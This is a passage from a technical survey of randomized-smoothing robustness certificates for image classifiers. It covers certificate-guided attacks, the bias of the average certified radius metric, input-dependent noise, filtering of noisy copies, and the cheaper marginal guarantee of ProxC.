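where $\kappa_i$ is positive if the boundary bends away from the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of curvature 2,200 times the distance to the boundary is enough to halve this share, provided the boundary bends away in all 3,071 directions. A boundary can therefore look flat in any one direction and still differ greatly from a half-space.

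Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that their attack on LiResNet didn't target the smoothed classifier directly, so the accuracy they measured isn't a reliable upper limit on certified accuracy.

Certificates can also help an attacker. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an attack whose steps are slightly longer than the certified radius at each point, so that it doesn't search where no adversarial example can exist. Once it finds an adversarial example, it computes a certificate there and moves back towards the original image within the certified ball, where the wrong label can't change. This attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and it reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. The older attacks' upper limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example were therefore too high. A larger geometric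 certificate would let the attacker skip even more of the space. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret.

The attack and the certificate must also measure distance in the same way. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports robustness under attack up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy, and attributes the difference to a conservative confidence bound from only 200 noisy copies. But the paper limits the attack by ℓ∞ distance and certifies an ℓ2 radius, and it uses a different model to find the attack's changes. The robustness figure also leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The paper rightly calls the result a consistency check, since the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from sampling, the worst-case region or a weak attack.

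### Noise, training and budgets

DSRS certifies more than the ordinary method on smoothed classifiers with generalized Gaussian noise, but the ordinary method with standard Gaussian noise does better than both. Comparing the two certificates on the same smoothed classifier measures what DSRS's second measurement adds. A user choosing a system needs a different comparison, in which each certificate is used with the noise and training that suit it best.

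Existing training methods also favour the ordinary certificate, because they try to raise $p_A$.

The number of settings tested also affects the comparison. Salman and colleagues, like many others, choose the best model separately for each radius and join the results into one curve. No single classifier achieves that whole curve, and a method tested with more noise levels or training settings has more chances to raise its curve.

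Small differences may also come from the choice of test images. With 1,000 images and a certified accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Testing both certificates on the same images and counting only those where the results differ gives a much more precise comparison.

### What the average certified radius rewards

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using ACR. The radius grows very quickly as $p_A$ approaches 1. With 100,000 noisy copies, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from zero to 0.76. An image with $p_A$ below 1/2 adds nothing to the ACR, so a training method can improve its score by neglecting difficult images.

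Their toy example has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is wrong on half the images. The other is right on every image, with $p_A$ = 0.9.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, always the same class | ACR, right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking by ACR changes twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 copies the useless classifier always has the higher ACR. With 100,000 copies, its ACR is about 1.9, compared with 1.3 for the useful one.

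Real training methods show the same bias. Compared with plain training on noisy images, the methods with the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 had more images with $p_A$ near 1, but also more with $p_A$ near zero. Sun and colleagues then set a new ACR record on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. They also reviewed ten conference papers that customized the model and claimed a new best result. Seven based the claim on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

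This bias can also hide the benefit of geometric information, which helps most when $p_A$ is moderate. Networks trained for a high ACR give fewer images a $p_A$ in that range. Splitting the runs between two noise distributions also lowers the largest certifiable radius on the easiest images, which ACR weights most heavily.

Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of $p_A$ over the test images instead. That works for comparing networks under the ordinary certificate, because $p_A$ and σ determine the radius. Comparing two certificates for the same smoothed classifier requires a different measure, such as certified accuracy at several radii, because both certificates start from the same $p_A$.

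### Measurements and approximations

Comparing two certificates is only meaningful if both are valid. A certificate can safely use sampled probabilities and proved Lipschitz constants, but one that relies on an unproved assumption, such as a cone-shaped boundary, can be wrong without any sign of it.

Some fast methods attach a confidence interval to an approximation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the noisy model runs with a calculation:

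1. Run the network once and approximate its response to noise by a straight line.
2. Treat the resulting scores as Gaussian, and convert them into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities.
3. Draw samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the top label wins, and put a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on $p_A$ into the usual radius formula.

The method is up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices. Lin and colleagues describe its guarantee as formal, but the interval in step 3 covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real network. The straight-line approximation is meant for small noise, whereas at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length 28, half the largest possible distance between two such images. If a network's scores are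 flat near the input and change sharply farther out, the calculation could give a $p_A$ near 1 even when the network gives many noisy copies another label.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) uses a learned model to predict the certified radius and compares the predictions with radii computed by sampling. The predicted radius exceeded the sampled radius for 19% to 23% of the test images, by 27% to 37% on average. Those images aren't necessarily vulnerable, because the true radius can also exceed the sampled one, but the predicted radius is unproven.

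### Choosing the smoothing noise for each input

Information noise can differ between inputs because the method uses it only around the original input and without changing the smoothed classifier. If the smoothing noise depends on the input, an attacker who moves the input also changes the noise, which the ordinary radius formula doesn't account for.

Suppose a base classifier for CIFAR-10 images returns label A within distance 54 of some input and label B everywhere else. With σ = 1, about 97.7% of noisy copies of that input lie outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier returns B and the ordinary formula certifies a radius of 2.0. If the rule for choosing σ gives a nearby input a σ of 0.95, only about 2% of its noisy copies lie outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier returns A there. This nearby input can be arbitrarily close to the first if σ can change that quickly under the rule.

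*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* derives the correct worst case. The worst losing region is a ball if the attacked input has a smaller σ than the original, and everything outside a ball if it has a larger σ. The allowed difference in σ shrinks as images get larger. The next table shows how small the attacked input's σ can be relative to the original's before certification becomes impossible even for an arbitrarily short shift.

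| $p_A$ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.6% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| 0.999 | 90.8% | 95.3% | 99.4% |

A radius of 1 can be certified for a CIFAR-10 image with $p_A$ = 0.999 only if every input within that distance has a σ of at least 95.3% of the image's own σ. In practice σ has to vary even less, because the attack's length also reduces the margin. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, who proved these limits, built a method that changes σ slowly enough to be valid. It reduced some problems of ordinary smoothing on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they say the design needs further improvement.

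### Discarding noisy copies

A filter that discards some noisy copies also seems to use knowledge about the region. Khilji and colleagues show when the remaining copies give valid evidence.

Their simplest counterexample has one-dimensional inputs and σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if the model is more than 90% confident, which happens below −1, where the label is 0, and above 1, where the label is 1. For an input at −0.1, a noisy copy is kept with label 0 with probability 0.184, kept with label 1 with probability 0.136, and otherwise discarded. Label 0 therefore makes up 57.6% of the kept copies, and the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry, the label changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away. The formula that includes the runner-up's probability, applied to 0.184 and 0.136, gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

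The retained probabilities alone can't give a positive radius that holds for every filter. For any majority above 1/2 that the winning label has among the retained copies, Khilji and colleagues construct a filter whose boundary is arbitrarily close to the input. They move the two retained tails farther apart, so that a tiny shift of the input greatly changes the balance between them.

The ordinary formula remains valid for a fixed, convex retained set when it uses the probabilities among retained copies. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. For example, the set of images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1 is convex.

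Some other sets are usable if one can prove a limit on how widely the retained copies spread around every possible input. Khilji and colleagues tested such a filter, which keeps two parallel bands, on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the same classes. At radius 0.2, the geometric proof certified 892 images, while a proof from the probabilities of being retained and getting each label certified 725. At radius 0.5, the geometric proof certified 381 and the other certified none. Ordinary smoothing without a filter certified more images at both radii, 948 and 529.

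Khilji and colleagues also checked published code that filters by confidence and puts the retained probabilities into the ordinary formula. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, that calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%, compared with 32.0% from the valid calculation for the same filtered classifier and 39.2% from smoothing without the filter. The 28-point difference doesn't measure the share of vulnerable images, because an invalid proof can still have a true conclusion. But in an attack on 128 images, they confirmed 12 label changes inside the supposedly certified radius.

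### Cost and security

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that papers on certificates rarely give users enough information to choose between methods. They ask for comparisons of memory, running time and how much of the work can run in parallel. Smoothing runs the model many times, but these runs can be spread over any number of GPUs, each with only enough memory for the model. Methods that propagate bounds through the layers may need only one pass, but that pass uses much more memory. The verification competition compares such tools with each other but doesn't include randomized smoothing.

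A larger radius also means little without knowledge of the data. A ball of radius 2 around an image might contain no other image in the dataset, or all of them. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" leads users to neglect other protections, a problem they call security theatre. They accept that even partial protection is better than none, but think the false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They don't provide evidence of how users react to certificates.

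### A cheaper guarantee for the average input

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose ProxC, which replaces most certificates with a quick check. Its guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs. With the usual setting, at most 5% of inputs will pass the check even though an attack has changed their label.

The check adds noise to the input once and approves it if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the ordinary certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and limit how many uncertified images the check approves. An attack of size $r$ can raise the approval rate, so they first reduce the 5% tolerance to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - r/\sigma)$. The next table shows this reduced tolerance and the results for an ImageNet network with σ = 0.5.

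| Attack size | Reduced tolerance | Certified by ordinary smoothing | Approved by the quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | no result |

The result is missing because the calibration set is too small. The rule adds one imaginary false approval to the count, so with 500 images the estimated rate can't be below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. At a tolerance of 0.08%, the check would need about 1,200 images before it could approve anything.

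Ordinary smoothing uses 2,000 model runs per image, and ProxC uses 51, of which 50 determine the label and one is for the check. A variant of ProxC runs the full certificate whenever the check rejects an image, and averages 829 runs per image at attack size 0.14. It approves 72.4% of images at that size, slightly more than the ordinary certificate, because the variant's guarantee allows some false approvals.

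The ordinary certificate's 0.1% error rate applies to every input separately. ProxC's 5% limit applies to all inputs taken together, not to a particular image or class, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error can exceed 5% for rare classes. The limit holds only if new images resemble the calibration set and the attacker, who may alter an image, does not control which kinds of images arrive. Because the 5% is a share of all inputs rather than of approved ones, if the check approves 56% of inputs, about one approval in eleven could be false within the guarantee. The measured rate was lower, at 2.3% of all inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate such errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

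The proof behind ProxC works with any valid certificate on the calibration images, including a geometric one. If a slow method certified more of those images, fewer would count as possible errors, so the threshold could be lower and the check could approve more inputs. Only the few hundred calibration images would need the extra model runs.
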